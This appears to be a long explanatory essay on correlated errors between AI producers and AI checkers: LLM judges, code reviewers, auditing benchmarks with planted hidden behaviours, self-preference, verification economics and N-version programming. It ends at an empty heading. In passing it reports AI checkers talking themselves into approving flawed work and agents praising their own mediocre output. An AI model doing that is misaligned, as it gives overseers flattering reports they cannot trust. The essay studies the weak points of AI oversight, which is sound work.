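# Correlated Errors When AI Systems Audit Other AI Systems

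## What it means for one AI system to check another

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to requests in writing. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software. Increasingly, they also use them as agents, which carry out a job over many steps with tools such as a database or a web browser. A second model often checks the result before anyone relies on it. This check is useful only if the second model notices the first one's mistakes, but the two may well make mistakes in the same places. Mistakes that tend to occur together are called correlated errors.

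The producer is the system whose work is being reviewed, and the checker is the AI system that accepts or rejects that work. People call the checker a judge when it gives scores and an auditor when it assesses a whole system. The producer and checker can be models from different companies, two copies of one model, or a single model that reviews its own work.

### What a checker does

Grading is the simplest case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for it. One tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before giving the number. Another shows the judge two responses to the same question and asks which is better. A third format adds a reference answer, which suits factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. A reference answer from a reliable outside source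 is ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome as established by something other than the models being compared. Without ground truth, the judge has only its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as the producer's.

Code review is a more demanding check. A developer submits a proposed change to a program as a pull request, and a reviewer reads it before it is accepted. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes the instructions that the company gives a model for this job. The model must flag only problems that the change introduces, cite the file and lines for each, and finish with a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The sample script then gives the model the changed lines and the names of the changed files, but no description of what the change is for. The model therefore has to infer the purpose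 from the same code it is judging. The Copilot reviewer on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, also reads linked issues and pull requests. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that this context helps when code looks reasonable on its own but does not match the project's requirements.

Developers also use checkers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Another model can assign the reward, without a person reading the response, by using a rubric, which is a list of requirements for the task. In the set-up that *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, the checking model marks each requirement as pass (1) or fail (0), and the reward is the fraction of requirements passed, so a response that meets seven out of ten gets 0.7. A checker's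 mistake does more harm here than a single bad grade, because the model being trained learns from it.

An auditor examines a whole model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for practice, each with hidden behaviour planted by researchers. An investigator agent questions one of these models over many turns, using tools that range from plain prompting to methods for inspecting the model's internal workings, and then gives its best guess at the hidden behaviour. The researchers can check that guess because they planted the behaviour, but an auditor of a commercial model has no known answer to check against.

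Any checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes work that is wrong, and a false rejection turns away work that is right. Reducing one often increases the other. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI balances the two. Its deployed code reviewer misses some bugs that a more sensitive one would catch, a tradeoff the team accepted because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training a code-writing model, which are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Correlated errors do harm mainly through false acceptance, because nobody has a reason to look again at wrong work once it has passed.

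### Why AI checking has spread

People cannot read everything that AI systems now write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of lines in each change a human developer put through rose by 105.9 percent in a year, and monthly changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Meta attributes more than 80 percent of that increase to help from AI agents. Its human reviewers gained no comparable capacity, and the company now sends low-risk changes through a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. Elsewhere, when people cannot keep up with the code, it often ships anyway, Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for MIT's business school.

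By early 2026, Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as all of the company's internal ones. Outside programming, AI judges grade benchmarks, filter training text and monitor deployed models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain that models are used this way because they are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators.

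AI systems now often review code that AI systems wrote. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that bots write, including those from Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

### The mailing list

Suppose the owner of an online shop has 6,000 customers on a mailing list and tells an agent to remove the inactive ones. The agent takes "inactive" to mean no purchase in the last twelve months. It looks up everyone's latest order and deletes the 2,100 people who fit. The owner meant only the 300 customers who had closed their accounts.

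A checker from another developer then reviews the job, using the owner's instruction, the old and new lists, and the order records. It too takes "inactive" to mean no purchase in twelve months, a natural enough reading in a shop. It tests the lists against that definition and finds that all 2,100 deleted addresses belong to people who haven't ordered in the past year, and all 3,900 remaining addresses belong to people who have. The checker passes the work with high confidence. The owner sees that two systems from two companies agree, and sends out the next newsletter.

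Of the 2,100 people who dropped off the newsletter list, only 250 had closed their accounts. The other 1,850 were customers in good standing who had not bought anything lately. Another 50 people who bought something during the year and then closed their accounts still get the newsletter.

The checker's tests were sound. If the agent had confused two date formats and deleted people who ordered last week, a check against the order records would have revealed the mistake, whichever model had written the query. That part of the job belongs to a measurable domain, meaning work whose success someone can test with little effort against something outside the models, for instance by running a program, multiplying factors or looking up a date. What the owner meant by "inactive" belongs to an under-measured domain, where success depends on intentions or facts about the world that no available test fully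 captures. The shop's database may well have had a field for closed accounts, but nothing in it recorded that this was the field the owner cared about. Neither system asked the owner, who could have supplied the ground truth.

The misreading is a shared error, a mistake that producer and checker both make on the same item, so that neither flags it. The approval that followed is self-certification, which means approval of AI work by the same system, or by systems that share its errors, with no outside ground truth. It counts as self-certification even though two companies were involved, because the order records established the dates but not the meaning of the word. Conversely, a model that reviews its own code and runs the program has outside evidence for whatever the run can reveal.

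### Three ways a check fails

The checker in the shop was competent and did not favour the agent whose work it reviewed. Many complaints about AI checkers concern lack of ability or favouritism, but fixing those problems does not necessarily help when two systems make the same mistake.

The simplest way an AI checker can fail is by being bad at checking. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one Claude agent wrote applications and another tested them, and at first the tester did its job poorly. It found real problems, then talked itself into treating them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially and miss subtler bugs. The engineer rewrote its instructions wherever its verdicts differed from the engineer's own. After several rounds the tester graded reasonably well, though it still missed bugs in the less accessible features. *AuditBench* documents a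 related weakness in auditing agents, which may fail to make good use of a tool's guesses about a hidden behaviour even when those guesses are accurate.

A checker may also favour the producer. In the same Anthropic project, agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer. A separate evaluator still tended to be generous to language models' output until the engineer tuned it to be sceptical. It is hard to tell how much of this generosity is favouritism, because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. The models still favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they were bad at.

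Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a way to separate self-preference from uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge had given the worse of two answers and measured how strongly it still voted for its own. Then they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from a different model and measured again. If the judge votes for the other model's answer just as readily, its vote reflects uncertainty about the question rather than self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied considerably. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave its own worse answers an average vote of 39.1 percent, of which 6.8 points remained after the correction; for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5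 points remained. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the method probably matters more than the exact figures. Even the remainder may not be favouritism, because a judge may repeat its own mistake while grading but recognise a different mistake in the other model's answer.

A checker can miss a producer's errors because it would make the same ones itself. For example, a producer might get 5 invoices in 100 wrong, and a checker might also get 5 wrong if it did the job alone. The checker can catch all of the producer's errors if its own would fall on different invoices, but it catches none if both would make the same errors on the same five. The checker is equally accurate and impartial in both cases, so testing it alone cannot reveal how much its errors overlap with the producer's.

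Gorbett and colleagues write that every scheme in which one model oversees another relies on the assumption that the two fail differently, and that almost nobody tests this assumption, although earlier measurements had already found substantial correlation between models' errors. Two systems' errors seldom overlap completely, even when both systems use the same model. OpenAI's reviewer left comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that its coding agent had written entirely, and 46 percent of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written code. The reviewer therefore catches some of its own model's mistakes, but the figures cannot include mistakes that both the agent and the reviewer missed.

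*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 26 February 2026), a theoretical paper, claims that an AI agent and an AI auditor with the same prior assumptions also have the same blind spots, so the system in effect certifies itself. If this is right, adding AI checkers can make more work appear verified while hidden errors accumulate. Measurements are needed to show whether this happens and how often.

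## What AI checking costs, and what the saving leaves out

The claim about self-certification comes from an economic model that Catalini and colleagues use to explain why firms would turn to AI checkers and why the cost of doing so might show up late. The model is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, an AI checker removes some costs and leaves others unchanged.

### The price of a check

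Each task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes for an AI agent to do the task: the difficulty of the task, divided by the computing power available multiplied by the stock of knowledge, public and private. Computing power and knowledge both grow, so this cost keeps falling. The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to find out whether the agent did the task properly:

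cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time before an outcome is known. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. An expert may need only an afternoon to read the investment proposal, but whoever approves it is accountable until the company succeeds or fails, and the formula includes that whole period in the cost. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned reviewer can often foresee a result, but it also raises wages. If wages rise with the square of experience, a reviewer with twice the experience earns four times as much, and the check costs twice as much.

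A firm gives a task to an agent when automation costs less than a human wage. It has a person check the result when the cost to verify is below the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for a check on that task. The measurability gap is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can affordably check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

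Suppose an economy has 20 tasks of equal size. Agents are cheaper than people on 14 of them, and experts can affordably check 10. The gap is (14 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.2. If 8 tasks are on both lists, the verifiable share is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, and agents are cheaper on 6 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call those 6 tasks the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge that the gap understates the zone, because it subtracts the tasks that experts can affordably check but agents don't do more cheaply (2 in this example).

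### Work that is easy to check

The model requires only that someone can tell whether an agent's answer is right, not that they understand how the agent reached it. For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than producing it. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. They call the opposite shaky verification, where people use something before anyone can check its effects. Their examples are the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could test for its long-term harm, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

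Factoring is about as easy to verify as work can be. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and the challenge is to recover them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher did so with Claude on 19 September 2026, using idle graphics processors, and that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on those processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one such processor would do in 30 years.

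*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors, each 135 digits long. Any computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second. Even a reader with a pencil can check the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

It doesn't matter who does the multiplication. Claude could check its own answer by multiplying the factors in an ordinary program, because a blind spot it shared with another model could not make the wrong factors give the right product. The result comes back almost instantly, so verifying the answer takes almost no effort. But multiplication can't settle other questions the news raises, such as whether RSA-2048, a much longer key in common use, is still out of reach for ordinary computers. Ivezic argues that it is. A second model might agree, but its agreement would count as evidence only to the extent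 that the model was independent of whatever produced the argument.

Software is among the easier kinds of work to check. In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says that programming has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, so the effects of the model should appear there first. He also expects the boundary between easy and hard checking to move, since AI is good at turning text, images and behaviour into data that someone can track and grade. If he is right, some work that is hard to check reliably today will become easy to check, and the case for AI checking will improve.

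### Putting a machine in the expert's place

For the remaining tasks, a firm can buy an AI check. In section 6.1.4 of their paper, Catalini and colleagues replace the human cost of verification with whichever is smaller, that cost or the cost of running a checking model:

cost to verify = the smaller of (wage × feedback delay ÷ experience) and (computation per check ÷ computing power)

Suppose an expert's check of a task costs $300, a model's check costs 40 cents, and the verification budget is $50. The task is too expensive for an expert to check, but it counts as verifiable if a model can check it. As computing power grows, the cost of a model's check falls towards zero, so a larger share of tasks is counted as verifiable even though experts haven't checked any more work.

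The cost term for human checking includes the feedback delay, which the term for AI checking leaves out. An expert who approves a ten-year investment is responsible for it for ten years. A checking model returns a verdict in seconds, but it still takes ten years to learn how the investment turned out, and nobody is paid to be responsible for it in the meantime. This omission makes no difference for RSA-896, which has no feedback delay, but it matters more as the delay gets longer.

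Catalini and colleagues add a penalty for shared errors. They assume that agents drift away from what people want at some rate wherever nobody can check them. When an AI does the checking, they multiply that rate by what they call the correlation penalty. They take this to be much greater than 1, because a checker trained on the same kind of material as the agent will probably accept the agent's plausible mistakes.

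### Four readings of one economy

Alignment in the model is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the agents' work still serves human intent. Human effort pushes it up and drift pulls it down. If T is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking agents, alignment gains T × (1 − alignment) in each period and loses drift rate × gap × alignment. It settles where the gain equals the loss:

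alignment = T ÷ (T + drift rate × gap)

No one has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If T is 0.3, the drift rate is 1, and the gap is 0.2, as in the 20-task economy, alignment settles at 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.60. At that level, the gain (0.3 × 0.4) and the loss (0.2 × 0.6) are both 0.12.

Now the firms buy AI checks for 3 of the 6 tasks that nobody could afford to check. The gap appears to shrink to 0.05, which gives an alignment of 0.86 in the formula. But if the checks catch nothing and shared errors triple the drift rate, the true gap is still 0.2 and alignment is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33.

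The model also includes a measure of harm, the share of the agents' work that is both unverified and misaligned. Before AI checking is introduced, 6 of the 14 automated tasks go unverified and 40 percent of the work on those tasks is misaligned, so the harm measure is 17 percent.

| Situation | Drift rate | Gap | Alignment | Unverified and misaligned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI checks | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 17% |
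| AI checks, as the firms read them | 1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 3% |
| AI checks catch nothing, drift triples | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 29% |
| AI checks work, drift still triples | 3 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 7% |

Catalini and colleagues do not work out the case in the last row, which weakens their conclusion. If the AI checks actually verify the three extra tasks, the economy ends up better aligned than it was without the checks, even with drift three times as fast. The penalty would have to exceed 4 before alignment fell below 0.60, and 24 before the share of unverified and misaligned work rose above 17 percent. Below those thresholds, the pessimistic result holds only if both shared errors speed up the drift and the checks do little real checking.

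### Where the model is weak

Everything in the third row depends on the correlation penalty, whose size Catalini and colleagues assume rather than estimate from data. They describe the penalty as capturing how the errors of agent and verifier vary together. But a correlation cannot exceed 1, and they give no rule for converting a measured correlation into a multiplier, so a researcher who found a correlation of 0.4 between two models would not know whether to enter 1.2 or 12.

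It is also odd that a useless checker makes matters worse than no checker. If it approves everything, the same bad work goes out as before, and alignment should stay at 0.60. For alignment to fall further, the approvals must change what people do. Catalini and colleagues suggest that firms might put more agents to work once checks look cheap, and that new models might train on output that older models have passed. Both are plausible, but each should have its own term in the equations, because a single multiplier on the drift rate doesn't show how much each contributes. A more ordinary cause would have the same effect. If firms respond to cheap AI checks by cutting human oversight from 0.3 to 0.1, alignment falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.3, again 0.33, without any shared errors.

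The penalty applies equally to every task that an AI system checks. That can't be right for RSA-896, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct, and it is doubtful for code with good tests. The paper partly addresses this by counting any check that has become measurable, such as a unit test, as part of doing the task rather than verification. Verification then covers only the harder checks that remain, where a large penalty is easier to believe. But a firm that buys an AI reviewer gets both kinds of check in one product and may not know which kind produced a given approval.

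Catalini and colleagues also give a thin explanation of why errors coincide. They mention shared training data and assumptions, but mostly they blame architecture, the internal design of a model. An agent and a checker with the same architecture share its blind spots. If so, using a checker from a different model lineage would fix most of the problem. In the mailing-list example, however, two companies' systems misread "inactive" in the same way, and a new architecture would not change how people use the word.

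Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 447*. Clark (2026) enjoyed the paper's ideas but thought its economic theory was there more for show than for support, and he suspected that AI had written parts of it. The acknowledgements do thank four chatbots for their work on the manuscript, and credit the humans with "intent and verification". Clark's criticism seems fair for the correlation penalty, which makes an untested guess look like a parameter. It is less fair for the cost formulas, which make it easy to see what a cheap check leaves out.

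### What an AI verdict is worth in human labels

The machine term also omits the cost of having people find out how often a checker's verdicts are wrong, which must happen before anyone can rely on them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimates this cost by comparing two ways of spending money on human labels to learn what fraction of a model's answers are correct. One is to have people mark a random sample of the answers. The other is to have people mark some answers to measure an AI judge's error rates, let the judge mark many more, and then use those error rates to correct the judge's total.

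The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

true accuracy = (share accepted − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that involve images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402. If it judged 1,000 answers, of which 500 were right, it would accept 422 of the right ones and 201 of the wrong ones. The model under test would seem to score 62 percent, and nearly a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. The formula corrects the score to 50 percent, but it divides by 0.442, the difference between the two rates, which more than doubles any error in the acceptance count. Errors in the two rates also affect the corrected score, and only more human labels can reduce those errors,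 however many extra verdicts the judge gives.

Choi and colleagues had eight models each judge the answers of the other seven, which gives 56 pairs. They did this on 8,000 text questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro and on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro. The judge saw the question, the options and the answer that the other model had chosen, and said whether it was correct. Both benchmarks are multiple choice with known answers, so the researchers could work out each pair's error rates from roughly 470,000 verdicts. For each pair they then compared the number of human labels that the two methods need for the same precision. Writing a for the tested model's accuracy, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, the ratio is:

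direct labels ÷ labels with a judge = a(1 − a)(s − f)² ÷ [a√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − a)√(f(1 − f))]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on the text questions, and none did on the image questions. For the imagined 1,000 answers above, the ratio is about 0.27, so using the judge would take almost four times as many human labels as marking a sample directly.

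This was hard to see from the judges' overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's text answers correctly, but its ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81 percent of those questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The best pair, with a ratio of 1.45, was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

Calls to a judge also cost money. Using API prices from 10 October 2026, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before using a judge is cheaper. For the six pairs that saved labels, the break-even prices were about $0.09 (GPT-5.5 judging Llama), $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $1 per human label, four of the 56 pairs save money. The 50 pairs that saved no labels can't save money at any label price, because they need at least as many human labels as the direct method and add the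 judge's fees.

These figures make the judge look somewhat better than it is, because they assume an ideal split of the human labels between right and wrong answers and leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. Direct marking can also work with fairly few labels. When the researchers divided 200 labels among bands of GPT-5.5's stated confidence, in proportion to the number of answers in each band, their estimate of its accuracy on the 8,000 text questions was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. When they gave every band the same number of labels, the typical error was 4.6 points.

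The study concerns the average quality of a model's answers, though, and many firms want a checker to find particular mistakes. An AI reviewer that points to a faulty line of code gives the developer something to test, so the comment can be worth paying for even if the reviewer's approvals are worth little. The study also doesn't separate wrong answers that the judge accepted because it would have made the same mistake from those it accepted through general weakness. It does show that running a checker can be a small part of the cost of knowing what its verdicts mean, and Catalini and colleagues have no term for the rest of that cost.

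### Who pays when the check fails

A firm can know all this and still prefer the cheap check. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of an agent's jobs contain a hidden error, and each error causes $5,000 of damage. An expert review costs $30 per job and catches every error. An AI review costs 10 cents per job and catches half, because the checker makes the same errors as the agent in the other half. Which review the firm prefers depends on who bears the damage.

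| Review | Cost per job if the firm bears all the damage | Cost per job if the firm bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $10.00 |
| AI | $50.10 | $5.10 |
| Expert | $30.00 | $30.00 |

The expert is the cheaper choice for a firm that pays for all the damage, and remains so until the firm's share falls below about 60 percent. A firm that pays for only a tenth of the damage is $24.90 better off per job with the AI review, while its customers and everyone else absorb $45 of damage. The AI review is still much better for everyone than no review, and it may be the best option where no expert is available at a reasonable price.

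Catalini and colleagues derive the same result more generally. A firm sets its verification budget to minimise the sum of what it spends on checking and what it loses to unverified, misaligned work. If failures cost it little, the budget shrinks towards the lowest feasible level. They expect experts to stay where liability is strict, as in health care, finance and defence, and to disappear where harm is diffuse or delayed. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the result as firms keeping the gains from unverified agents while risk rises for society.

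Murray reports that competition adds to the pressure to release systems before people have fully checked them. One company's verification tools and safety findings also help rivals that did not pay for them, so each company has a reason to let the others go first. Buyers often can't tell carefully checked work from work that was only approved, and if both sell for the same price, the careful seller loses money.

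Catalini and colleagues propose making firms pay for damage through strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that an outsider can audit. In the Farsight interview, Catalini argues that standard incident reports would let insurers price a risk that nobody can currently see. In the example above, the firm would bring back the expert if a rule raised its share of the damage from a tenth to two thirds.

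Liability works less well if a firm misjudges its own risk. In the model, the better aligned a firm's agents are, the less it gains from checking them. A firm that estimates its agents' alignment at 0.86 expects 14 percent of their unchecked work to go wrong. If the true figure is 0.33, 67 percent will go wrong, and the firm will value a further check at about a fifth of what it is worth, even if it has to pay for every failure. It will discover its mistake when the failures come to light, which may take years on a task with a long feedback delay.

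## How an error gets past two checkers

Catalini and colleagues gave no rule for converting a measured correlation into their penalty for shared errors. Basic statistics does provide an exact rule for the narrower question of how often two models miss the same error, using only each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

### The arithmetic of a joint miss

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 false claims and decide whether to accept each one. Each model wrongly accepts 10 percent. When both accept the same false claim, the result is a false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues give its probability as follows, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the error correlation:

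chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap expected by chance. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model accepts 10 percent of the 100 claims that the first wrongly accepted, which is 10 claims, or 1 percent of the total.

The second term is the extra overlap. If each model scores 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right, the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both models are wrong, minus p₁p₂, which is the extra overlap. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying ρ by both standard deviations gives the extra overlap. The standard deviation of each score is √(p(1 − p)), where p is that model's error rate. When both error rates are 10 percent, each standard deviation is 0.3, so the second term is 0.09 × ρ.

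| Error correlation | Both models miss | First model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, by one method, for pairs of models from different families (0.26) and from the same family (0.36). The last column gives the share of the better model's errors that the other model's disagreement reveals. It is 1 minus the ratio of the joint miss rate to the smaller of the two error rates. The models here are equally good, so the share applies to either.

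The share of claims that two models both get wrong cannot exceed the smaller of their error rates. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of claims if their errors are unrelated, and on 5 percent if the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one. In the second case the correlation between their errors is only 0.69, because the weaker model also makes errors of its own. If the stronger model is the producer and the weaker one is the checker, a correlation of 0.69 means that the checker catches none of the producer's errors.

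The same correlation also multiplies joint misses by a larger factor as models become more accurate. At error rates of 10 percent, a correlation of 0.26 makes joint misses 3.3 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At error rates of 1 percent, it makes them 27 times as common (0.27 percent against 0.01 percent).

### A better checker or a more different one

Suppose a producer is wrong on 10 percent of items and a firm can choose between two checkers. The first comes from another developer, is also wrong on 10 percent of items, and makes errors that have a correlation of 0.26 with the producer's. It would let errors through on 3.3 percent of items. The second comes from the producer's own family and is wrong on only 5 percent of items, but its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the producer's. It would let errors through on 2.9 percent. The second checker is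 the better choice even though its errors are more correlated with the producer's, and it would remain so until its error rate reached about 6.6 percent.

A checker from a different family can also be too inaccurate to help. If it were wrong on 20 percent of items, errors in 5.1 percent of items would get through, compared with 4.2 percent for a checker from the producer's family with a 10 percent error rate. These calculations hold the correlation fixed as accuracy changes, but in real models the correlation may change too.

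Making the checker different from the producer helps much more if it brings the correlation between their errors close to zero. If each had a 10 percent error rate and their errors were unrelated, only 1 percent of outputs would be wrong and still pass the check. A checker that might share all its errors with the producer would need an error rate of 1 percent or less to guarantee the same result.

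*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the same choice for a manager who needs two versions of a safety program. Pairing the best development method with a very different but much less reliable one can give a worse system than using the best method twice. Two inferior methods can also make a better pair than the two best, if their weaknesses differ enough. The paper adds that managers seldom know the methods' strengths well enough to tell which situation they are in.

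### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs the versions side by side and acts on the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in about three runs per million. Researchers have begun new experiments with the method now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

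Some engineers also proposed using agreement as a test. They would run two versions on many inputs and treat any matching output as correct, so they wouldn't have to work out the right answers themselves. Like a check by a second AI system, this works only if the two rarely make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that had caused trouble in an earlier experiment. They accepted each program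 only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that a common set would not filter out common faults.

Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 27 programs, 9 from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The researchers ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

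Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given each program's failure rate, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain them.

Some pairs of programs shared hundreds of failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times in the million tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those tests and on 613 others. Chance would have produced less than one shared failure. The correlation between the two was 0.59, the highest their failure rates allow. The same Irvine program shared 325 failures with another Virginia program, where chance would have produced about two, but their correlation was only 0.22. When programs are this reliable, even a modest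 correlation makes them fail together far more often than they would by chance.

The unshared faults that Knight and Leveson describe were slips, such as typing the wrong index in a list of coordinates, while the shared ones were misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

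The experiment had limits. The programmers were students, and their programs were at most 1,004 lines long. Two programs that failed on the same test may have given different wrong outputs, so comparing them might still have revealed some of the failures. Two checkers that can only accept or reject will always agree when both are wrong about a false claim. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

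The result was also less damning than its reputation suggests. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three-program systems built from the 27 versions were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of those systems were still less reliable than some of the single programs. The average improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and nobody could assume that a particular combination would do well.

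### Hard items and separate minds

Sharing information did not cause the students' common mistakes, since they worked apart. A year before the journal paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published a model that explains how this can happen. They gave every input a difficulty, meaning the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. On any single input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes:

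chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first part is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic job some inputs are harder than others, so even perfectly separate programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

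The same reasoning applies to two AI checkers. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 false claims are easy and each checker misses an easy one 2.5 percent of the time. The other 200 are hard, and each checker misses a hard one 40 percent of the time. Each checker then misses an average of 20 easy claims and 80 hard ones, or 10 percent of the total. Both miss an average of 0.5 easy claims (800 × 0.025²) and 32 hard ones (200 × 0.4²). They therefore both miss 3.25 percent of the claims, instead of the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. This can happen even if the checkers share no code, training data or designer. When one checker misses a claim, there is an 80 percent chance that the claim is hard, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

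Hardware engineers apply similar reasoning to physical conditions. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which would be enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because difficulty varies from input to input in the example, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. But adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

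Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 false claims, the second checker finds a different 200 claims hard. Each checker still misses 10 percent of the claims, but only 0.44 percent get past both.

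Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify counting on such a favourable pattern in a real project. They cite one experiment with a negative correlation, but they call it rather contrived, and researchers had planted the errors. The model is still a reason to vary how checkers work as well as who built them. A checker that runs a program probably struggles with different cases than one that only reads the code. Two models that read the same code with the same instructions use much the same method, even if different companies built them.

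### When the checkers share parts

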